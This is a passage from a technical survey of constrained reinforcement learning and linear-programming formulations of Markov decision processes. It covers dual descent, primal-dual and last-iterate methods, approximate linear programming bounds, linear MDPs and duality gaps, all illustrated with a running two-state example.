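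The main example is a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a place between them. If the agent is trained with a weighted reward for being in each place, the best policy breaks at least one requirement unless all three weights are equal. With equal weights, every policy is equally good. So an agent cannot learn the task from rewards of this form, although the task is easy to state as a constrained problem.

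### Oscillation and averaging

Dual descent alternates between finding the best policy for the current λ and updating

λ ← max{0, λ + η·[C(π) − b]}.

The multiplier λ rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is below it. In the example, λ starts at 0 and η = 1. For seven rounds the best policy is "move from A, stay in B", and λ rises by 0.15 each time, to 1.05. Then "always stay" is best, and λ falls by 0.1. From there the method repeats a cycle of five rounds, three with "always stay" and two with the other policy. It never produces the optimal policy, but over a cycle the average return is 2.1 and the average cost is 0.6.

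This works in general because λ accumulates past violations. Each round raises λ by at least η times the excess cost, so if λ starts at 0, the excesses over T rounds add up to at most the final λ divided by η. As long as λ stays bounded, the average violation shrinks like 1/T.

One way to turn the sequence into behaviour is to store all the policies and draw one at random for each run. Drawing "always stay" with probability 0.6 and the other policy with probability 0.4 gives the right averages, but two runs in five then use a policy that breaks the limit. Averaging the action probabilities instead is a mistake, since the resulting policy moves from A with probability 0.4 and has a cost of 0.643. Averaging the occupancies and then normalising gives the correct probability, ¼, but requires knowing or estimating the occupancies.

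Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep updating the multipliers λ after training, while the agent acts. They train one policy that takes λ as an additional input, so the agent switches behaviour when it falls behind on a requirement. For long-run average rewards, they prove that the resulting trajectories meet all the requirements with probability one. The average return is within η·B²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds the gap between a reward and its requirement in a single step. In a simulation with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs met all the requirements.

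Solving an MDP in every round is expensive, so primal-dual methods take only one policy step per price update. Ding and colleagues apply the natural policy gradient update to the rewards r − λ·c. With exact advantages and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that after T rounds the average loss in discounted reward is at most

7/((1−γ)²·√T).

The average violation has a similar bound, which also grows as the room to spare ξ shrinks. Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. The bound for the plain policy gradient shrinks only like 1/T^(1/4) and depends on both numbers. With estimated advantages, the natural gradient method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ sampled trajectories.

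*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) gives an algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset, assuming that the transition probabilities are linear in known features. The algorithm needs only about 1/ε² samples, and the data need to cover only the policy that its output is compared with. It again outputs a policy drawn at random from all those it has produced.

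### Avoiding violations altogether

The average over many rounds can satisfy a limit even when many individual rounds break it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, distinguish soft violation from hard violation. Soft violation is the sum of all excesses minus all shortfalls, or zero if that total is negative. Hard violation is the sum of the excesses alone. In the dual descent example, the soft violation never exceeds 1.15, but the hard violation grows by 0.3 per cycle and reaches about 60 after 1,000 rounds.

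A simple way to avoid violations in the final result is to aim for a stricter limit. Bai and colleagues replace b with b − κ, and choose κ large enough to cover the algorithm's remaining error. Because λ* is the rate at which the best return falls as the limit tightens, this lowers the best return by about λ*·κ. In the example, a limit of 0.59 lowers it to 2.09. Their method extends randomised linear programming with a multiplier for each limit, and needs a generator. It uses about 1/ε² samples to find a policy that has no violation and is within ε of the best return, while the best earlier method needed about 1/ε⁵.

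Their guarantee covers the final policy, not the exploration that leads to it. Avoiding violations during learning is harder. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, every method with zero hard violation assumes the learner knows some safe actions in advance.

### Making the last policy the right one

Since 2022, researchers have looked for methods whose final policy is good without averaging. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from dual descent and adds an entropy bonus of strength τ to the return. Each λ then has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly with λ instead of jumping.

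In the example, solving the soft Bellman equation with τ = 0.1 gives a best policy that moves from A with probability 0.38 at λ = 1, 0.25 at λ = 1.08 and 0.22 at λ = 1.1. The correct multiplier is now 1.08, and solving the MDP with it gives the randomised policy directly. A smaller τ distorts the return less, but the same change in probability then happens over a narrower range of λ, so the method must find the multiplier more accurately. With τ = 0.01, the probability falls from 0.38 to 0.25 between λ = 1 and λ = 1.008.

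Lu and colleagues also add a small quadratic penalty on λ. The table gives the number of gradient evaluations needed to come within ε of the best return and within ε of satisfying every limit, for different numbers of policy updates per update of λ. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Policy updates per price update | Gradient evaluations | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/ε^3.5 | 10,000,000 |
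| 2 | 1/ε^2.75 | 320,000 |
| 3 | 1/ε^2.375 | 56,000 |
| about log(1/ε) | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

The first three rows require a good initial policy, which takes about log(1/ε) extra updates to find. Without one, a method that updates the policy once per change in the Lagrange multiplier needs 1/ε⁵ evaluations. This is the simplest kind of method to run, and it was the only kind without a competitive guarantee. An earlier version by Müller and colleagues needed on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ evaluations and applied only to tasks with a fixed number of steps. Many other analyses assume that the process can start in every state, but Lu and colleagues do not.

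These counts are for exact gradients in small MDPs, with an extension to policies that are linear in known features. In experiments on small problems, the one-update method converged faster than earlier last-iterate methods and did not oscillate. Lu and colleagues leave large control tasks to future work.

### Concave objectives

A squared penalty on the limit can also break the tie between policies. The augmented Lagrangian subtracts (β/2)·[C(π) − b]² from the ordinary one when the limit is close to binding. At λ = 1 the example's objective becomes

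2.1 − 3·d(B,move) − (β/2)·[d(B,stay) − 0.6]²,

and its only maximiser is the optimal occupancy. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), by the same four authors as the dual descent analysis, uses this classic technique. Its guarantee is weaker, at 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations, and it assumes that every state has positive starting probability.

The squared term makes the objective nonlinear in d, so it is no longer the return of any MDP. It is still concave in d, and the set of feasible occupancies is unchanged and convex, so every local maximum is still global. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) studies how to maximise any concave function F(d). Its examples include penalised limits, exploring as evenly as possible by maximising the entropy of the state frequencies,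 and keeping the state frequencies close to those of a demonstration.

The Bellman equation fails for such objectives. The worth of visiting a state depends on how often the policy visits it overall, so one cannot add up rewards step by step. Fenchel duality restores a reward by introducing an opponent who chooses it:

F(d) = min over z of { Σ z(s,a)·d(s,a) − F*(z) },

where F* is the version of the conjugate for concave functions. For any fixed z the policy faces an ordinary MDP with reward z, which Zhang and colleagues call a pseudo-reward. They obtain the policy gradient by solving a saddle-point problem over z from sampled trajectories. With exact gradients and one parameter per state and action, gradient ascent comes within order 1/t of the optimum after t steps, and converges exponentially fast if F is strongly concave. The proof requires a positive starting probability in every state.

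The recovery problem also arises here. To explore the two-state example evenly, a policy should spend half of its discounted time in each state, as "always stay" does. At that optimum the pseudo-reward is the same in A and B, so every policy is a best reply to it, including the one that moves from A and spends three quarters of its discounted time in B.

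## When does the linear program stop describing the original problem exactly?

Every program so far has a variable or an equation for each state. A warehouse that stocks 20 products, with 0 to 9 units of each, has 10²⁰ states, which is too many to write the program out, and some MDPs have infinitely many. Practical methods therefore approximate V, d or both.

The linear program can stop being exact in two ways. It and its dual may have different optimal values, which is a positive duality gap. Or their optimal values may be equal but differ from the best return in the MDP. Replacing V with a weighted sum of fixed functions causes the second failure, so a zero duality gap is not evidence of a good policy.

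### Fewer variables for V

Approximate linear programming, which Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed in 1985, writes V as

V(s) = w₁·φ₁(s) + … + w_k·φ_k(s),

where the φᵢ are chosen in advance and have the name basis functions. The value program then has k variables, the weights, but it keeps all its inequalities.

If the constant function 1 is the only basis function in the two-state example, then V(A) = V(B). The constraint for staying in B requires V(B) ≥ 6, so the solution is V = (6, 6) and the objective is 3 instead of 2.25. With these values, staying in A appears to be worth 1 + 3 = 4 and moving 3, so the greedy policy is "always stay", which earns 2.

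The dual of the restricted program has one equation per weight instead of one per state:

Σ_s φᵢ(s)·(flow error of d at s) = 0 for i = 1, …, k.

Fathi and Lee (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning*, state this dual in terms of costs. For the constant function, the equation requires only that the flow errors add up to zero, so d sums to 1. The best such d puts all its weight on staying in B, for a value of 3. Strong duality holds because these are ordinary linear programs, but no policy produces this d, since half of the runs start in A and so no policy can spend all its discounted time in B.

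A poor choice of basis functions can leave the linear program with no feasible solution. If the only basis function is 1 in A and 0 in B, then V(B) = 0, which violates the inequality for staying in B. In the dual, no constraint limits d(B,stay), so the objective grows without bound. Including the constant function prevents this, because any V satisfies every Bellman inequality once a large enough constant is added to it.

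### How far off can the answer be?

The standard error bound comes from de Farias and Van Roy, in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, published in 2003. Let V̂ be the solution of the restricted program, and suppose that the constant function is a combination of the basis functions. Then

Σ_s μ0(s)·|V̂(s) − V*(s)| ≤ 2/(1−γ) · min over w of max over s of |V_w(s) − V*(s)|,

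where V_w is the combination with weights w. In the example, the constant closest to V* = (3, 6) is 4.5, with an error of 1.5 in each state. The bound is therefore 4·1.5 = 6, and the actual average error is ½·3 + ½·0 = 1.5.

The proof of the bound starts with the combination V_w closest to V*, whose largest error is ε. V_w can violate the Bellman inequality by at most (1+γ)·ε, because TV_w is within γε of V*. Adding a constant k to V_w raises every slack by (1−γ)·k, so k = (1+γ)·ε/(1−γ) makes it feasible. The shifted V_w is within ε + k = 2ε/(1−γ) of V*. Every feasible V lies on or above V*, so minimising μ0·V also minimises the average distance to V* under μ0, and V̂ is at least as close on average as the shifted V_w. In the example, this construction gives (9, 9), which is feasible but higher than necessary.

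The bound depends on the worst error in any state, which de Farias and Van Roy say is typically huge in large problems. In one of their examples, a queue holds up to N−1 jobs and costs x² per step when x jobs are waiting. The optimal cost has a quadratic, a linear and a constant term in x. The basis functions 1 and x² leave out the linear term, so the worst error grows in proportion to N, although long queues are rare.

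Their refined bound divides the error in each state by h(s), where h is a positive combination of the basis functions that satisfies

γ·(largest expected value of h in the next state) ≤ β·h(s) for every s and some β < 1.

They call h a Lyapunov function, and the bound becomes

Σ_s μ0(s)·|V̂(s) − V*(s)| ≤ 2·(μ0·h)/(1−β) · min over w of max over s of |V_w(s) − V*(s)|/h(s).

Setting h = 1 gives β = γ and recovers the simple bound. For the queue, h(x) = x² + 2/(1−γ) works with β = (1+γ)/2. If the objective weights follow the long-run distribution of the queue, the refined bound does not grow with N.

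A good approximation of V* matters only if it leads to a good policy. Let π be greedy with respect to a feasible V̂. By the gap identity, the objective at V̂ exceeds J(π) by the average slack under π. The slack of a greedy action is V̂ − TV̂, which is at most V̂ − V*, so

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ Σ_s d^π(s)·[V̂(s) − V*(s)].

For "always stay" the bound is ½·3 = 1.5, while the true loss is 0.25. The bound weights errors by how often the greedy policy visits each state, while the restricted program minimises errors weighted by its objective. Any positive weights give V* in the exact program, but in the restricted program the choice of weights affects the answer. De Farias and Van Roy suggest weights that resemble the expected visits and, because those visits depend on the policy, propose either guessing their general shape or solving the program repeatedly with updated weights.

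### Fewer constraints, or a restricted d

The restricted program still has one inequality per state-action pair. Solving it with only a sample of these inequalities takes less computation, but V̂ may then fall below V*. In the example, dropping the inequality for staying in B gives V = (2, 2) and an objective of 1, which is no longer a useful upper bound. De Farias and Van Roy proved an error bound for sampled constraints in 2004. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues object in *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (2019) that the sample has to follow a distribution that depends on the optimal policy. They add that the bounds for restricted V are not very informative if no combination of basis functions comes close to V*.

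Suppose instead that d can only be a mixture of the occupancies of "always stay" and "move in both states". Every mixture satisfies the flow constraints, and the best one is "always stay", with a value of 2. This is below 2.25, but a real policy achieves it. In the dual, V now has to satisfy the Bellman inequalities only on average under each of the two occupancies.

A combination of general features may break the flow constraints or have negative entries. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues set negative entries to zero, normalise within each state to get a policy, and penalise constraint violations. The policy's loss exceeds the best trade-off between loss and violation in the family of combinations by at most a constant times ε. The computing time depends on the number of features and on 1/ε, but not on the number of states. The guarantee holds even if the features describe V* badly, but it compares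 the policy only with that family.

Fathi and Lee keep the restriction on V, but after each solution V̂ they add TV̂ to the basis and solve again. In the example, V̂ = (6, 6) gives TV̂ = (4, 6). Combinations of (1, 1) and (4, 6) include every function on two states, so the next solution is V* itself. In larger MDPs, TV̂ is feasible whenever V̂ is, so each round does at least as well as one step of value iteration. The method therefore converges to V* for any positive objective weights, provided that the solver can enforce every inequality. With sampled inequalities, Fathi and Lee prove that each new function still brings an improvement and that the method stops, but not that it reaches V*.

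### When both players are restricted

In the restricted linear programs, as in the game between V and d, a family for V that contains V* can still be too small to rule out a bad d. This affects only policies read from d. For example, if V must be a multiple of (1, 2), the program still finds V* = (3, 6), and the greedy policy is optimal.

But the dual has only one equation left, which requires the flow error at A plus twice the flow error at B to be zero. The weights d(A,stay) = 0.01 and d(B,stay) = 0.745 satisfy it, although they do not sum to 1. Their objective is 2.245, within 0.005 of the optimum, but the recovered policy is "always stay", which loses 0.25. Shrinking d(A,stay) toward 0 while still satisfying the equation brings the objective arbitrarily close to 2.25 without changing the policy.

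Bas-Serrano and Neu (2019) prove in *Faster saddle-point optimization for solving large-scale Markov decision processes* that the saddle-point problem for the long-run average reward can stop describing the original problem exactly. Their MDP has three states in a row, with rewards 1, 0 and 3. From the middle state, an attempt to go left or right succeeds half the time, and both ends lead back to the middle. Going right gives an average reward of 1 per step, and going left gives 1/3. V is restricted to multiples of (−1, −1, 1), which include an optimal V, and d is unrestricted.

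Weights of 1−ε on the left state and ε on going left from the middle violate the flow constraints, because no process could spend that much time in the left state. An unrestricted V-player would exploit this error by lowering the value of the middle state below that of the left state. The family forces these two values to be equal, so the V-player cannot respond. The gap Bas-Serrano and Neu measure is only ε, but the recovered policy always goes left and loses 2/3.

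They add a condition called coherence, which requires that whenever an allowed d breaks the flow constraints, some V in the family can lower L by an amount comparable to what an unrestricted V could achieve. When the families satisfy coherence and contain an optimal pair, their extragradient algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best in time of order N³/ε times the square of the mixing time, where N is the number of variables after the restriction. They also note that in 2018 Chen, Li and Wang claimed convergence to the optimal policy without such a condition.

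### Linear MDPs

In some MDPs the features describe the dynamics themselves, and restriction costs nothing. An MDP is linear if every state-action pair has a known vector φ(s,a) of F features such that

r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·ω and P(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·ψ(s'),

for some vector ω and some vector ψ(s') for each next state. For any V at all, this gives

r(s,a) + γ·E[V(next state)] = φ(s,a)·θ, with θ = ω + γ·Σ ψ(s')·V(s').

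The right-hand side of every Bellman inequality therefore depends on only F numbers, and so do the action values of every policy. The total reward of d and its inflow to each state likewise depend only on the F numbers λ = Σ d(s,a)·φ(s,a). *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (Gabbianelli, Okolo and colleagues, 2023) adds λ and θ to the two programs as variables and shows that this changes neither the feasible occupancies nor the optimum. V and d still have an entry for every state, but an algorithm needs to compute them only in the states it visits. According to *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022), picking the action with the largest φ(s,a)·θ at the best θ gives an optimal policy.

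The two-state example is a linear MDP with three features, which are whether the next state is A, whether it is B, and the reward. For V*, θ = (1.5, 3, 1). Staying in B has features (0, 1, 3), so its value is 3 + 3 = 6. Staying in A has features (1, 0, 1), so its value is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Here there is only one fewer feature than there are state-action pairs, but F can stay small when the number of states is very large.

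### Learning a linear MDP from a fixed dataset

Gabbianelli and colleagues use these programs to learn from recorded transitions, drawn from the occupancy D of some behaviour policy. Let Λ be the average of the matrix φ(s,a)φ(s,a)ᵀ over the data. They write λ = Λβ and optimise β. For tables, Λ has the frequencies D(s,a) on its diagonal, so β is the familiar ratio w = d/D. The gradient with respect to β is the average over the data of

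φ(s,a)·[r + γ·V(s') − φ(s,a)·θ],

which one recorded transition estimates without bias, even if nobody knows Λ. After each step on β, an inner loop takes many gradient steps on θ, so that φ·θ approximates the action values of the current policy. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimated values by an exponential update. At the end the algorithm returns one of its policies at random.

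The data must cover the features of the best policy. If the behaviour policy is known, the relevant number is

C = x·Λ⁻¹x, where x is the average of φ(s,a) over d*.

In the tabular case, C is the sum of d*(s,a)²/D(s,a). With coin-flip data in the two-state example, it is (1/16)/(1/4) + (9/16)/(1/4) = 2.5. Suppose instead that the behaviour policy always stays in A and flips a coin in B. The data then never include moving from A, so the tabular sum is infinite. With the three features, C is finite, about 10.2, because the features of the missing pair are a linear combination of those of the other three. The learner can therefore infer the value of moving from A, but only because the features already encode where each action leads.

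For an unknown behaviour policy, C uses Λ⁻² instead, and the method comes within ε of the best normalised return after about

F²·C²·log m / ((1−γ)⁴·ε⁴)

samples, where m is the number of actions. This improved on 1/ε⁵ for earlier practical methods, but the lower bound is 1/ε². Gabbianelli and colleagues blame the nested loops for the difference. The algorithm by Hong and Tewari for problems with cost limits reached 1/ε² a year later. Gabbianelli and colleagues also gave the first sample bound for learning from fixed data under average reward, again with 1/ε⁴.

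All of this assumes correct features. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that poor coverage makes a cautious learner too conservative, whereas wrong features make it confidently fit the wrong function. More data can't correct the error from wrong features. The restriction V(A) = V(B) is an extreme case, since it produced a suboptimal policy even when the MDP was fully known.

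A small family of candidate value functions may not be enough, even if it contains the optimal one. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) constructs MDPs in which the learner has only four candidates for the optimal action values. The true values are among them, the family is closed under the Bellman operator, and the data cover the best policy. The first state offers two actions, which lead through two large groups of intermediate states to two different rooms. In one room, the data include an action that gives reward 1. In the other, one of two actions gives reward 1, but the data include neither.

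The learner must therefore find out which first action leads to the well-documented room. All intermediate states have the same optimal value, so the four candidates do not distinguish the groups. The learner can find the same intermediate state in two separate records, one of entering it and one of leaving it, which takes about √n samples for n states. Or it can detect that the better first action gives a slightly higher reward, by Δ, which takes about 1/Δ² samples. A learner can thus know V* almost exactly without knowing which policy is safe to use. Liu and colleagues show that a convex penalty that keeps the policy near a reference policy removes this difficulty, and they improve the sample bound for this case from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε². Their result also needs a condition for estimating the values, such as closure under the Bellman operator.

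### Neural networks

The set of functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent is generally not convex, and this can create a duality gap. For example, a very limited network might be able to output only V = (0, 6) and V = (6, 6). Only (6, 6) satisfies the Bellman inequalities, so if the V-player commits first, the value is 3. If the d-player commits first, the V-player picks whichever function makes L smaller. L is linear in V, so the smaller of the two values is at most their average, which is L at the midpoint (3, 6) = V*. L is at most 2.25 there for every d, and the d-player can attain 2.25 by choosing d*, so the gap is 0.75. If the family contained all mixtures of the two functions, it would contain V* and there would be no gap.

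Larger networks reduce the problem, because a network twice as wide can output the average of two smaller ones. But the convergence proofs for gradient methods rely on averaging the iterates, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their outputs. This is one reason Dual Actor-Critic needed its extra remedies.

For neural policies under cost constraints, Paternain and colleagues bound the duality gap in terms of how well the network can approximate other policies. *LOLLA* (2026) relies on this bound for a learned controller of wireless links. The bound doesn't cover training error, so training may still end far from the best parameters.

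Enforcing the inequalities approximately adds another error. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) studies a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as a constraint's slack approaches zero. For a barrier of strength η, the largest error in the action values lies between

η·(smallest constraint weight) and η·(sum of the constraint weights)/(smallest objective weight).

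Both bounds shrink in proportion to η, but one can be much larger than the other. The analysis has one constraint weight for each combination of state, action and next action. With 50 states, two actions, constraint weights of 1 and equal objective weights that sum to 1, the bounds are η and 20,000·η.

### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, the linear program can fail if V is allowed to be any function. Suppose the states are 0, 1, 2, …, the only action moves from n to n+1 with zero reward, and the discount is 1/2. The true value of every state is 0. But V(n) = −c·2ⁿ satisfies each Bellman inequality with equality for any c > 0, so the value program has no minimum because c can be arbitrarily large. The proof of weak duality fails because it sums d(n)·V(n) over all states. Starting from state 0, d(n) = 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so every term is −c/2 and the sum diverges.

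A Lyapunov function h also solves this problem. The program then allows only functions V for which |V(s)|/h(s) stays below some constant. If two such functions V and V′ differ by at most c·h(s), then TV and TV′ differ by at most c·β·h(s), with β < 1. T is therefore a contraction again, and every feasible V lies on or above V*, as in the finite case. If rewards are bounded, h = 1 is enough, and only bounded V are allowed. In the example, 2ⁿ grows too fast to serve as h because it would need β = 1. With continuous states, V* must also be regular enough to average over next states, which is usually ensured by assuming compact action sets and continuous rewards and transition probabilities.

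The gap can be zero without any optimal policy. Suppose that an MDP has one state, and that action k = 1, 2, 3, … pays 1 − 1/k. The value program has the minimum 1, and occupancies come as close to 1 as one likes, but none attains it. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, in *The Linear Programming Approach*, therefore keep the two questions apart. In terms of rewards, a suitable pair of programs always satisfies

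best value of the occupancy program ≤ best return ≤ best value of the value program.

A zero gap turns both inequalities into equalities. Obtaining a policy from the occupancy program also requires some d to attain its best value.

Without discounting, the occupancies may lose mass altogether. The average-reward value program is to

minimise ρ subject to ρ + V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + E[V(next state)] for every s and a,

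where ρ is a reward per step and V(s) measures the relative advantage of starting in s. Its dual maximises Σ d(s,a)·r(s,a) over nonnegative d that sum to 1 and have equal inflow and mass in every state. Now let each state n = 0, 1, 2, … offer a choice between staying for a reward of 0 and advancing to n+1 for a reward of 1. Always advancing earns 1 per step. But nothing flows into state 0 from below, so a steady flow cannot advance from 0, and hence not from 1 or any later state. The occupancy program therefore has the value 0. If V must be bounded, adding up the inequalities for advancing over many states gives ρ ≥ 1, so the duality gap is 1.

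If V may grow with n, then V(n) = −n and ρ = 0 satisfy every inequality. This closes the duality gap, but both programs now give the wrong value, because the best policy earns 1.

Extra conditions are needed to keep the mass from escaping. For example, a penalty that grows with n would make it unattractive to advance forever. For average-cost problems with general state spaces, Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre show that, under their assumptions, the occupancy program has a solution and the duality gap is zero. The value program also has a solution if a suitable sequence of functions approaches its optimal value. For countable states, *Linear Programming formulation of Markov Decision Problems in countable state space* (1994) gives sufficient conditions for an optimal solution and a zero gap, without assuming that every policy settles into a single set of states.

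### Average reward

The average-reward programs can also fail with only two states, because they leave out the starting distribution on the assumption that the start has no lasting effect. If we remove the moving actions from the two-state example, the process stays wherever it starts. Both programs then have the value 3, from staying in B forever, but a run that starts in A earns 1 per step.

If every policy eventually settles into a single set of states, the feasible d are exactly the occupancies of policies, and the programs are exact. The original two-state example does not satisfy this condition, because "always stay" can settle in either state. It satisfies a weaker condition called weakly communicating, which means that some policy keeps visiting all the states except any that every policy eventually leaves for good.

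In the example, feasibility requires d(A,move) = d(B,move). If this shared weight is positive, d is the occupancy of the policy recovered from it. If it is zero, d divides its mass between staying in A and staying in B. In this case, a policy with fixed action probabilities that starts in A either stays there forever or eventually moves to B and stays there, so it can put all the mass on A or all of it on B, but cannot split it. The attainable set is therefore a triangle without the interior of one edge, which is not convex.

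Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, prove that strong duality still holds in this case, even with a limit on cost. With costs as before, let staying in B cost 1 and set the limit to 0.6. The linear program's optimum, d(A,stay) = 0.4 and d(B,stay) = 0.6, lies on the missing edge and has value 2.2. A policy that moves from A with probability of about 0.0025 and from B with probability of about 0.0017 has a cost of 0.6 and earns 2.198. Policies that move less often can get closer to 2.2 but can't reach it. The minimum of the dual function is also 2.2, at λ = 2.

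Their proof has three steps. First, policies attain every point in the interior of the feasible set, so their best return comes arbitrarily close to the optimum of the linear program. Second, ordinary linear programming duality applies to that program. Third, the Lagrangian is linear in d, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. Policies attain all the corners, so the dual function is the same for policies as for the linear program. The theorem requires only that some policy meets the limit, not that the Slater condition holds. Yu and colleagues use it to analyse a learning algorithm for linear MDPs whose total loss and total violation over T steps grow like T^(2/3), compared with T^(3/4) for the best earlier bounds. Over a million steps, that is 10,000 instead of about 32,000, ignoring constants.

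They leave open what happens in MDPs that are not weakly communicating, and a small change to the example shows that strong duality can fail there. Suppose we remove only the action of moving from B, and start in A. A policy with fixed action probabilities either stays in A, with return 1 and cost 0, or ends up in B, with return 3 and cost 1. Only staying in A meets the cost limit, so the best return for these policies is 1. The dual function is the larger of 1 + 0.6λ and 3 − 0.4λ, and its minimum is still 2.2, so the gap is 1.2. A policy with memory closes this gap by deciding once, at the start, to stay in A forever with probability 0.4 and to move to B otherwise. Under discounting, memory never helps in this way.
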